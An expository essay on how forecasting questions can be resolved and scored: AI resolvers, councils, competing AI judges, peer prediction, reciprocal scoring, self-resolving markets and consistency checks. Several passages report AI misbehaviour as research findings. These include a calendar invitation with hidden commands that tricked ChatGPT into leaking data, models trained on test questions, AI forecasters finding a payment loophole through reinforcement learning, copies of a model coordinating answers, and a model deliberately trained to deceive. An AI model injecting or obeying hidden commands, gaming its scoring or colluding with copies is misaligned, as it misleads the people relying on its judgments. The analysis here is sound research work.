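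The fallback matters more than it may seem to, because few small organizations can promise to publish a test, or host a judge, for ten years. Gooen wanted someone to run a simple web service offering several unchanging versions of a process, and to be trusted to keep it online. In June 2026, Gooen announced that the institute was moving into maintenance mode, which illustrates the difficulty but is not evidence against the proposal.

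Developers can also game the test. A company might train its model on the test questions or similar ones, and the model could then rank first without being the best resolver. A company that enters forecasters in a tournament would have a reason to do this, because its model could then be chosen to resolve the questions they forecast. When the top two models are half a percentage point apart on a 500-question test, three more right answers would put the second one first.

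Chance can also change which model wins. Suppose two models would get 90% and 91% of such questions right in the long run, and their errors are independent. On 500 questions, the worse model will score higher about 30% of the time. Choosing it would lower accuracy by only one percentage point. The bigger problem is that forecasters can't tell which model will judge them.

Using whichever model leads at the due date hardly matters on a clear question, because any good model will give the same answer. But suppose a question has an ambiguous clause. One leading model would read it in a way that makes YES 95% likely, a rival would read it in a way that makes YES 10% likely, and each has an even chance of leading at the due date. Forecasters would then mostly be predicting which model will lead. Their best forecast is 0.525, with an expected Brier score of about 0.25, no better than forecasting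 0.5 on every question. If the organizer had committed to the first model in advance, the best forecast would have been 0.95, with a much better expected score of about 0.05.

A rule based on general ability would also tend to pick a model related to one of the leading forecasters, similar to Gemini 3 Pro's double role in the FutureSearch test. The rule can exclude models from any company that has entered a forecaster. It can also be based on how well models resolve new questions that careful people have answered and developers haven't seen, rather than on general ability.

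### Leaving the decision to a council

A group of people can decide questions when neither a locked model nor a leaderboard's winner seems suitable. In 2019, forecasting researchers set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, whose members had technical expertise in AI and volunteered their judgment. Any forecasting project could send it a question through a form. If members didn't have time for every request, an organization called Parallel Forecast would decide which to take. The council planned to keep its verdicts in a database. If the council grew large, it could choose members at random for each question.

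Its founders were concerned about cases like that of a hypothetical forecaster who predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could learn to play the board game Othello better than any human just by playing against itself. By 2020 the technology was very plausibly good enough, but nobody had built the program. A literal resolver would have entered NO, even though the forecaster had been right about the progress of AI. The founders suggested asking instead whether experts would be more than 95% confident that someone could build such a program with the technology and resources available. Answering that question takes someone who understands the field, because no web page records the answer.

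Experts can also compare results when researchers have switched from one benchmark to another, or decide whether a program relied on "hard-coded domain knowledge". When the criteria don't settle a case, experts can say so and explain why. Their published rulings can serve as precedents, which makes later rulings easier to predict.

The founders also saw a danger in this. Such questions are useful only if forecasters find it easier to study the subject than the judges. If council members are known to dislike a line of research, someone forecasting how promising it will look in three years may do better by reading the members' old blog posts than by reading the research.

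A forecasting council should exclude anyone who has bet on the question or has a forecaster in the tournament, to avoid conflicts of interest. In finance, for example, committees of major market participants vote on whether a company or country has defaulted on its debt, which would trigger a payout on contracts called credit default swaps. According to a16z crypto, critics have accused these committees of opacity, inconsistent decisions and potential conflicts of interest. Traders make much the same complaints about UMA's voters.

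Expert time is scarce, so a council might do more good by choosing the AI resolver than by ruling on individual questions. It could compare the leading models once a year and publish its choice, which would apply to thousands of questions. Unlike a fixed rule, a council could notice that a company had trained its model on the test.

But the council must choose before its members can see how the candidates would resolve any question that is due. If members know that one model would resolve a disputed question YES and another would resolve it NO, their vote on which model to use becomes a vote on the answer. For questions that run over several years, the council could announce each year's resolver the previous December and forbid changes during the year.

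### Letting AI judges compete

In September 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued against relying on a single AI judge. He was responding to a demonstration that a calendar invitation with hidden commands could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data. The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes his warning that if an AI hands out money, people will put a demand for all of it "in as many places as they can." Buterin preferred an open market in which anyone can enter a model or check the models, and a human jury evaluates them. AMBCrypto reports that he wanted language models to help the jurors, and that he also worried about subtler manipulation, in which people dress up a proposal to appeal to an AI.

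The post *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, by an employee of the Ethereum Foundation, explains the idea with a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade. The teacher grades only 100. Several AI models grade all 1,000, and the model whose grades are closest to the teacher's on those 100 decides the rest. Because the models' developers don't know which 100 the teacher graded, they have to make their models grade all 1,000 well.

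For forecasting, organizers would collect answers to every question from all the competing resolvers, then draw some questions at random for people to resolve. The resolver with the best record on those questions, or a combination of the best few, would supply the remaining answers. Anyone trying to corrupt a result would not know in advance which model to attack. Competitors would also have a reason to build a better resolver than the current leader, which they lack when the resolver is locked.

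Ethereum's supporters have tried this as a way to divide money rather than resolve forecasts. Their Deep Funding project pays for open-source software that Ethereum depends on. In the first version, jurors compared pairs of software projects and said how many times more valuable one was than the other. Competing models assigned weights to about 4,300 projects, and the most accurate models determined how the money would be divided. Buterin committed more than $170,000 for the projects, and the modelers competed for another $30,000.

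The jury was the weak point. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) counts 611 votes from 51 jurors over a winter and spring. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, whose author built a later version of the voting tool, jurors disagreed about which project was more valuable 40% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, and jurors found it independently and equally often, each would have been right only about 72% of the time. Jurors also exaggerated, typically rating one project as worth five times as much as the other, when the ratios that best fitted all their answers together were typically only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times more valuable than Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After this answer was reconciled with the others, Solidity ended up with about a quarter of all the money.

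Jurors resolving forecasting questions should agree far more often, since most of these questions have a factual answer. But they would probably disagree on contested questions, where a good jury matters most.

The contest also rewarded models for predicting the jury. One entry described in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* learned the software projects' values only from how consistently each had won its comparisons, and put Ethereum's core software at the top. That is a reasonable way to summarize the jury's opinions, but it can't estimate the value of a project that the jury never compared. A resolver built to predict its checkers might likewise learn that they usually enter NO when the evidence is thin, and do well without finding better evidence.

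Deep Funding's organizers later turned the contest into a set of prediction markets. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that they had $350,000 to allocate. Model builders would trade on the value of each software project, and would make or lose money depending on whether they moved the price toward the evaluators' judgments. In the design described in *Deep Funding*, a jury would check markets whose prices had moved a lot, or that somebody had paid to have checked. Because these markets aren't chosen at random, checking them can't show how accurate the other markets are.

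Finding jurors was still difficult. When the new voting tool opened to the public in December 2025, Buterin publicized it, but after three months only about 20 people had completed the process. Most of the data came from people the organizers had contacted personally, and the best came from sessions in which an organizer sat with a software maintainer and went through the questions.

The tool also showed jurors an AI's summary of each project and its suggested answer. When maintainers judged the components their own software relied on, the tool filled in weights from an AI, and they typically corrected four to seven entries. The organizers had generated those weights to set the markets' starting prices, so the same AI influenced both the prices and the people who were supposed to check them. The jurors found this help useful, and without it there might have been even less data, but their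 agreement with the AI is weak evidence that the AI was right.

A forecasting organizer could avoid much of this by paying checkers and hiding the AIs' answers from them. But a contest with many entrants and few checks would still tend to reward luck. Suppose 20 resolvers are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, and people check 100 questions. The chance that at least one resolver gets 98 or more right is about 92%, so a better resolver that is right 97% of the time could easily lose. Real models share many of their errors, which reduces the effect, but the winner's score will still usually be higher than its true accuracy. Organizers need a second set of checked questions to measure that accuracy.

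### How to compare two resolvers cheaply

All four approaches at some point require knowing which of two resolvers is better. An organizer needs to know this before locking in a model or checking that a leaderboard has picked a good one, and a council or jury needs to know it to choose. Comparing two resolvers takes much less work than measuring either one.

To find which of two resolvers makes fewer errors on a set of YES/NO questions, people need to check only the questions where the resolvers disagree. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those questions can't affect which has more errors. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,500 questions, which is about how many disagreements changing the prompt produced between the Gemini agents in the FutureSearch test. At 13 minutes each, checking those 100 takes about 22 hours, compared with 325 hours for all 1,500.

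To put it in symbols, let x be the number of disagreements on which X is wrong, y the number on which Y is wrong, and s the number of questions they both get wrong. Then

X's error rate − Y's error rate = (x + s)/1,500 − (y + s)/1,500 = (x − y)/1,500

and s cancels. If the checkers side with Y on 65 of the disagreements and with X on 35, X's error rate is higher by 30/1,500, or 2 percentage points. For new questions of the same kind, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 1.3 points. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

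The estimate of 22 hours may be too low, because resolvers tend to disagree on hard questions. If each of these questions took half an hour to check, the work would take 50 hours, still far less than 325. The checkers shouldn't know which resolver gave which answer. The method also works if "annul" is a possible answer. Two resolvers who disagree can then both be wrong, but the checkers' answer will show it.

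The comparison can't measure s, the number of errors the resolvers share. If they share none, the error rates in the example are 4.3% for X and 2.3% for Y. If they share 60, the rates are 8.3% and 6.3%, but the results of the 100 checks would be the same. An organizer who wants to know whether Y is good enough to use, and not just better than X, also has to check a random sample of the questions on which the two resolvers agree.

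### When the less accurate resolver is the better choice

A resolver that makes fewer errors can still be worse for ranking forecasters if one of the forecasters makes the same errors. Suppose forecaster B is truly better than forecaster A, with a Brier score 0.020 lower. Resolver Y gets 2% of questions wrong, but A makes nearly all the same mistakes. Resolver X gets 4% wrong, but its mistakes have little to do with either forecaster. As shown earlier, a resolver's errors shift the gap between two forecasters' scores by twice the error rate times the difference in the probabilities they gave to the resolver's wrong answers.

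| | Resolver Y | Resolver X |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2% | 4% |
| Average probability A gave to them | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average probability B gave to them | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Shift in A's favor | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Result (true lead: B by 0.020) | A leads by 0.012 | B leads by 0.012 |

Resolver X makes twice as many mistakes as Y but gets the ranking right. Y would be better for settling bets, because half as many people would receive the wrong payout.

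Checking disagreements can reveal this problem too. If X and Y never make the same mistake, they will disagree on 90 of 1,500 questions, 30 because of Y's errors and 60 because of X's. Once people have resolved those 90, the organizer can rescore A and B on them and see how much each resolver had changed the gap between their scores. The check would again miss any mistakes that X and Y share.

Organizers should make this comparison on earlier questions and choose a resolver before they score the new ones. Otherwise, they could see how each resolver ranks the forecasters and then find an argument for the one that puts their favorite first.

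### One question under all four approaches

Traders bet more than $6 million on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. a16z crypto asks whether such a market should follow official information, which would make Maduro the winner, or a consensus of credible reporting, which would favor the opposition. Suppose the question was "Will Maduro win?" and its criteria mentioned both standards without ranking them.

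With a locked resolver, a careful trader could have tested this case before betting. The trader would write imaginary news reports in which the government announces a victory and the opposition publishes conflicting vote counts, then run the model on them 21 times. If it answered YES in 19 runs, traders would know that it gave priority to official information, and the market's creator could still rewrite the criteria before trading opened. Disputed elections are common enough that someone might well have thought to run this test. If nobody had, the model would have applied an interpretation of the criteria that nobody had knowingly agreed to.

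Under a selection rule, the trader could have run the same test only on the models available at the time. A new model might have taken first place before election day, and it might have given more weight to independent reporting and been better at judging whether the opposition's vote counts were genuine. But skill at weighing evidence would not show which standard the question's author meant to put first.

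A council could have heard arguments from both sides, published its reasons and annulled the question if the criteria didn't settle it. The $6 million at stake would have justified a few days of its members' time, provided none of them had a bet on the outcome. If the council's only job was to choose an AI resolver, it would have had to do so before election night, because by the next morning anyone could have checked how each model would resolve the question.

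In an open competition, people checking a random 100 of 1,500 questions would have had a one in 15 chance of drawing this one. If they hadn't drawn it, the answer would have come from the resolver that did best on the checked questions. Most of the checked questions would probably have been plain matters of fact, such as sports results, which reveal little about how a resolver handles conflicting rules. If traders could pay for a check, the side that expected to lose would surely have paid for one. A human jury would then have decided the question, and competing resolvers that anticipated this would have tried to predict the jurors' decision.

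The question's author could have prevented the problem by stating that the electoral authority's declaration would decide the resolution. All four approaches would then very probably have resolved the question YES. But the market would have been about the authority's announcement, so a forecaster who expected Maduro to lose the vote and claim victory anyway should have bet on YES.

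## Can forecasts be scored when no one can check the answer?

No one can check how many American lives a federal mask mandate would have saved in 2020, because the United States had no such mandate. Clearer wording couldn't settle this question, though it could have settled the one about Maduro.

An organizer could instead ask how many people will die if the government mandates masks and how many will die if it doesn't, then score whichever question resolves and annul the other. But the difference between the two forecasts is not the effect of the mandate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that a government is more likely to mandate masks when deaths are high, so a forecaster who is certain that masks save lives may correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

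Researchers have proposed several ways to score forecasts without a recorded answer. Most compare forecasters with each other, and one looks for contradictions among a single forecaster's answers.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays people based on how their reports relate to other people's. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) recommends it for matters of preference, for facts that cost too much to check and for events in the far future. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005, scoring each report by how well it predicted the report of a randomly chosen peer.

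Suppose many analysts each read a different study of a policy and report whether their study found a benefit. Everyone starts out 90% sure that the policy helped, and each study has an 80% chance of being right. An analyst whose study found no benefit should still expect 62% of the others to report one. If the organizer paid analysts for agreeing with each other, this analyst would expect to earn more by falsely reporting a benefit.

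Peer prediction treats the report as a forecast instead. The organizer can use the known 90% and 80% figures to calculate what each report implies about a peer.

| Analyst's report | Implied chance that a peer reports a benefit |
|---|---|
| Benefit | 78% |
| No benefit | 62% |

The analyst's score is the Brier score of the implied forecast, with the peer's report as the outcome. The analyst who found no benefit believes 62%, so reporting honestly gives a lower, and so better, expected score (0.237) than lying (0.265).

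*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes two weak points. First, the analysts' findings must be related, because otherwise one analyst's report can't help predict another's. Second, honest reporting is only one of several stable outcomes. If all the analysts report a benefit whatever their studies found, each scores 0.047, much better than the average of 0.187 when everyone is honest (lower is better). If one analyst reported no benefit instead, that analyst would score 0.148, so no one has a reason to switch.

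The organizer also has to know everyone's starting beliefs. Drazen Prelec removed this requirement in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the score:

score = ln(actual share giving your answer / typical predicted share) + prediction score

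The "typical" share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The prediction score is zero for someone who predicts the shares exactly and negative for everyone else. Higher is better for both parts.

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people expected. Suppose the policy in the example failed, so 80% of the studies found no benefit. Given their starting beliefs, the analysts would typically have predicted only 34%. Reporting no benefit then earns about 0.85 on the first part, and reporting a benefit earns about −1.17. An analyst who found no benefit has better reason than the others to suspect that this finding is common, even without knowing that the policy failed.

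Prelec's result requires a large group of people who share the same starting beliefs and update them correctly, and it doesn't remove the temptation to coordinate. When the two parts of the score are weighted equally, as above, the participants' scores always add up to zero. If they all give the same answer and predict that everyone will, they each get zero, which is also the average when everyone is honest, so they can skip reading the study without lowering their average score.

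These methods reward people for reporting what they found or believe, which can be wrong even when everyone is honest. If all the studies had missed the same side effect, the analysts could report them faithfully, score well and still be wrong about the policy.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed a simpler method. They recruit forecasters with strong track records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Suppose the question is how many lives a mask mandate would save, and the other group's median is 30,000. Someone who predicted 25,000 wins a larger prize than someone who predicted 50,000, even though nobody knows the true number.

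Forecasters have a reason to research the question carefully if they expect the other group to do so, but they might expect it to be lazy instead. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling. Once they all expect one of these answers, none of them gains by giving a different one.

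Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that one forecaster always does the serious work and that the others know this. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone who does the serious work reaches the same number. The last assumption is hard to meet, since good forecasters often disagree after a lot of research.

In June 2021, they tested the method on questions that would soon have answers, such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases on 30 June. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on actual outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in an earlier tournament. In the control group, prizes went to people drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error on a standardized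 scale, where lower is better.

| Group | Best guesses only | Full range of each forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecaster panel | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes for best guesses (p = 0.40), and both did better than the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes (p = 0.03) for the full range of each forecast, which included people's estimates of unlikely highs and lows.

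This is good evidence that people try about as hard when the target is an expert panel's forecast. It is weaker evidence about unanswerable questions, because the 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what actually happened. On a truly unanswerable question, neither the panel nor the people predicting its forecast would have that incentive.

A second study came closer to this situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a federal mask mandate to save about 30,000 lives that year, and a combination of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save more than 40,000.

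Nobody can check those figures, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of that September. The teams agreed with each other, but both were far too low. They could still have been right about which policies worked best. Later research supported their low ranking of contact tracing and of bans on large gatherings, but gave less support to their ranking of the stay-at-home order as the best single policy.

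In an anonymous survey afterward, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, although the differences were small on average.

A later tournament on existential risk similarly asked people to predict each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and those who were worst put it at 7%. The paper suggests that the first group may have understood other people's arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do, so if most superforecasters gave low numbers, anyone who also gave a low number would predict the others well without understanding their arguments.

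### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays out on its own last forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give a probability. After each one, the market ends with a small fixed probability, such as 2%, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast then stands in for the true answer. If it is r, a forecaster who moved the market from q to q′ receives

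payment = r · ln(q′/q) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q))

Someone who moved the market from 0.5 to 0.7 would gain 0.17 if the last forecast were 0.8 and lose 0.17 if it were 0.4.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because they could otherwise profit by misleading whoever came next. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster whose evidence could point to either 0.49 or 0.99, followed by a final forecaster with almost no evidence. If the first forecaster honestly reports 0.49, the second will report roughly the same, and the first will score −0.693 because the forecast they agree on is uncertain. If the first falsely reports 0.99, the second will believe it, and the first will get a much better score of −0.055.

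With enough later forecasters, new evidence washes out the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The theorem has these conditions:

- Forecasters are fully rational, try to maximize their expected payment and know that the others do too.
- They share the same starting beliefs and know that they do.
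- Different evidence always leads to a different probability, so others can infer a forecaster's evidence from an honest forecast.
- Given the true answer, one forecaster's evidence provides no information about another's.
- Everyone's evidence has some minimum value, and nobody's evidence comes close to settling the question.
- At least k more people forecast after anyone whose payment depends on the last forecast.

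The number k depends on how good the evidence is. If each forecaster's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, their formula implies that 21 later forecasters are enough to keep the expected last forecast within one percentage point of an earlier forecaster's own belief, whatever that forecaster reports. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, it takes 149. (When forecasters have only two possible reports, lying means telling a big lie, and six later forecasters are enough to make honesty the best strategy in both cases.)

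Everyone repeating the same forecast is also an equilibrium, but forecasters after the first then earn nothing beyond the flat fees, because they don't move the market. This improves on peer prediction, where the analysts in the example earned more by ignoring their studies.

Srinivasan and colleagues left empirical tests for later. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders based on the final prices, which were later found to be right about 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so this doesn't show that people would forecast well in a market if they knew no one would ever check the answers.

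### Consistency checks

The last method needs only one forecaster. If someone gives a 50% chance that a policy will reduce deaths and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one forecast is wrong, and we can tell without knowing whether the policy reduces deaths.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure such contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For a forecast p that something will happen and a forecast n that it won't,

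guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n))

This is zero when p and n add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057, even though the total is also off by 10 percentage points, because errors near 0 and 1 count for more.

Researchers wrote ten kinds of consistency check. One requires a model to give the same answer when a question is rephrased. Another, the conditional check, requires the probability that two events both happen to equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The researchers ran the checks on versions of eight language models from 2024, using questions from forecasting sites and others generated from news articles. They compared the models' consistency with their Brier scores.

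Across all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for the news questions. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random variation in forecasts, gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. These figures are encouraging, but they come from little more than a dozen forecasters, and better models tend to do better at everything. The models' error rates on a test of college-level knowledge also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

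The conditional check tracked accuracy best on the forecasting-site questions, with a correlation of 0.92. The check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

Some checks reveal little because a forecaster can pass them by saying 50% to everything. Such a forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and two others that also involve combinations of events. On the news questions, the three checks it fails had correlations between 0.63 and 0.77, while six of the seven it passes had correlations of 0.30 or less.

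A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be inaccurate. Suppose several independent policies each have a 90% chance of reducing deaths. Forecaster A gives each policy a 90% chance, forecaster B gives each a 10% chance, and both derive all their other probabilities correctly from these. Neither contradicts itself, so a trader can't guarantee a profit against either. But A's expected Brier score is 0.09 and B's is 0.73. Consistency checks can't distinguish A from B because they test only for a profit that is guaranteed whatever happens.

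For the same reason, training a forecaster to be consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions on certain checks. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on those checks, but not reliably more consistent on others or more accurate. They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

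### When the forecasters are AI systems

The methods that compare forecasters depend on people having separate information. Copies of one AI model share their training, and if they also read the same documents, they may have no separate information.

Under reciprocal scoring, two teams made up of copies of the same model could match each other's medians almost exactly without doing any research. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams' membership secret so that friends can't coordinate, but copies can give the same answer without communicating. In a self-resolving market, the last copy to forecast would know little more than the first. Using models from several companies helps only partly, because any number of models as correlated as those in Kota's panel are worth fewer than two independent votes.

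AI systems may also be better than people at finding loopholes. Srinivasan and colleagues considered a version of their market that pays each forecaster sooner, based on the forecast made a fixed number of places later. If that number is even, forecasters can alternate between 0 and 1. Each forecast then reverses the previous one and matches the one that determines its payment, so the formula gives every forecaster an infinite reward. People might never think of this, but reinforcement learning could reward a model for finding it by chance. The preferred design, in which everyone's payment depends on the same last forecast, closes this loophole.

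Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used a form of peer prediction that pays nothing when a model always gives the same answer. Several different models judge whether a series of answers is correct. For each pair of models, the method counts how often both say yes, both say no, or they disagree in either direction, and calculates

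(both yes × both no) − (only first yes × only second yes)

The method does this calculation for two batches of questions and multiplies the results. If both models always say yes, the "both no" count is zero, and so is the score. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

But the formula rewards shared errors as well as shared knowledge. Suppose two models judge 100 policies, half of which helped. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they both say yes to about 34 policies, both say no to about 34, and each says yes alone to about 16. The formula gives them 34² − 16² = 900. Two copies of one model that say yes to the 50 policies with the most favorable press coverage, and no to the rest, get 50² − 0² = 2,500, even if press coverage is unrelated to whether a policy worked.

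Mytsyk and colleagues made use of the similarity between copies of a model. To train a model not to abandon its answers to please the user, they sampled a group of its responses and rewarded each with the Bayesian truth serum. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The model already had many correct beliefs, so getting it to report them was enough to raise its accuracy. The same training would not correct a false belief, because the score depends only on what the model's own responses have in common.

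*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) reports the most extensive experiments. In its method, a small model called the expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant scores higher the more its answer raises this estimate. For example, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69, if the estimate rises from 10% to 20%.

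Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model was about 60 times smaller. The researchers used the questions' known answers only to measure the results.

How well the scores tracked accuracy depended on the subject. The correlation was 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. It also depended on the expert. For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues advise testing several experts on questions with known answers. That is sensible, because without known answers an organizer couldn't tell whether right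 or wrong answers were scoring higher.

The experiments also varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest participants still scored better when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The deceptive participants had been told to deceive. A group of models that all make the same unintentional error might be harder to catch, because none of them would give a conflicting answer.

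### Models grading one another's forecasts

A more direct approach is to have models read each other's forecasts and grade them. An early example, *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024), asked 16 leading models of mid-2024 for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks) would exist by 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5%. Each model then graded all the forecasts, including its own, against a list of criteria.

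The grades were consistent, with a reliability of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But models can agree on how well a forecast is argued without being able to identify which probability is right. If such AI exists by 2030, the forecast of 47.6% will get a Brier score of 0.27 and the forecast of 3% will get 0.94. If it doesn't, they will get 0.23 and 0.001.

A Perplexity model won the peer review despite having the lowest rating of the 16 models on a leaderboard based on human votes, and a Gemini model that ranked third on that leaderboard came last. Neither ranking measures forecasting accuracy, so the disagreement doesn't show which one to trust. Davide and colleagues also note that the median was close to an expert survey's estimate of 10%, but that estimate was for 2027, and models trained on public discussion of AI may have been repeating what experts had said.

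Anyone using these methods can mix in questions that will resolve soon, without telling the forecasters which ones will count. In the study by Karger and colleagues, total COVID-19 deaths served this purpose and revealed an error that the teams' agreement had hidden. With AI forecasters, such questions would also show whether high peer scores go with accuracy or only with similarity to the other models. They can't show which is true for the unanswerable questions, because a model could be good at predicting how many people will die and still be wrong about how many a policy would save.

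## Can forecasts be left for a far more capable AI to judge?

Some questions that nobody can answer today may be answerable later. A much more capable AI might be able to work out from old health records roughly how many lives a federal mask mandate would have saved in 2020. Forecasters could write down their estimates now, and an organizer could score them once such an AI exists.

*Can We Place Trust in Post-AGI Forecasting Evaluations?*, a LessWrong post by Gooen (17 February 2019), proposes leaving forecasts for a far more capable AI to judge. It describes a tournament or market in which most questions come due shortly after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Organizers would sign contracts in advance requiring someone to evaluate the forecasts and pay the winners. The questions might lapse if AGI took more than 30 years. Otherwise, the evaluation would start once AI passed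 a specified threshold.

The plan works only if contracts survive the arrival of AGI. Gooen estimated a more than 20% chance that legal contracts would still exist after AGI had been around for what felt to people like two years.

One attraction is that a better judge might cheaply specify how to evaluate a question and then evaluate it, which are among the main expenses of forecasting. Organizers could then ask very broad questions. In *ozziegooen's shortform*, Gooen gives "Is moral realism true" (roughly, whether some moral claims are objectively true) as an example of an abstract question on which it is hard to know whose answer to trust. Gooen's 2019 post also suggested forecasting whether it would be obvious by 2025 that post-AGI forecasts were a terrible idea. It still isn't obvious, but commenters raised serious objections.

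### Effort that may never pay off

One commenter argued that a p% chance of a question never resolving works roughly like a p% tax on the effort of forecasting it well. Suppose a week of research would add $3,000 to a forecaster's prize, and the forecaster values that week of their time at $1,000. The research is worth doing if the organizer is certain to pay. If there is only a 20% chance that anyone will judge the question, the expected gain is $600, which is less than the $1,000 the week is worth, so the forecaster is better off guessing.

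Gooen replied that it matters why the question doesn't resolve. In Gooen's example, there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in a week, and someone offers to take $50 now and pay back $70 in two weeks. The deal is good for anyone who wasn't going to spend the $50 that week, because they get $70 if they live and the $50 would be useless to them if they died. Halving the payout to account for the chance of death would make the deal look like a $15 loss (Gooen wrote $5).

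This is right about money but not about effort. A forecaster who spends a week on research loses a week they could have enjoyed, whether or not the world ends afterward. Gooen acknowledged that the percentage might still matter if forecasters contribute time instead of money. An organizer could compensate by offering a prize five times as large. If the organizer pays it one time in five, the average cost stays the same, and so does the average reward for a forecaster who doesn't mind the gamble.

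Another commenter doubted that the prize would be worth anything. If AI kills everyone, nobody has a use for money, and if a friendly superintelligence gives everyone a life of luxury, a prize adds little. Money would matter in a future with an economy like today's, but even there a small sum might buy luxury for a very long time. Gooen expected money to remain valuable, because someone with a millionth of humanity's resources might get a millionth of everything future AIs produce. People who disagreed could sell their claims to people who wanted to be rich after AGI. This would work with only a few buyers, but a forecaster's incentive would be limited to what those buyers would pay.

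Delay does harm even when payment is certain. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that forecasters can't go through many cycles of predicting, checking and improving on questions that take years to resolve. Practicing on past events is an imperfect substitute. If every question waits for AGI, forecasters get no such cycles, and the organizer can't give more weight to those with better records. Gooen had argued that the important thing was what forecasters would think of the evaluation, rather than how it would actually happen. A commenter replied that good predictions require empirical feedback.

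Gooen estimated a 2% chance that people would consider the idea useful in ten years, in which case it would probably be worth between $10,000 and $20 million. The critic who had described the tax estimated a less than 4% chance that the idea would add over $1 million more value than paying smart people for their best opinions. They disagreed more about whether anyone would take part than about these numbers. The critic doubted that such a market could get even six traders to do serious work. Gooen was more hopeful about small groups of superforecasters, who wouldn't have to place bets.

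### Betting on next year's price

A commenter suggested paying traders sooner through a chain of markets. Each year's market would pay out according to the price in the following year's market, and only the last market, a year before AGI, would depend on the judge. Traders would then tie up their money for one year at a time.

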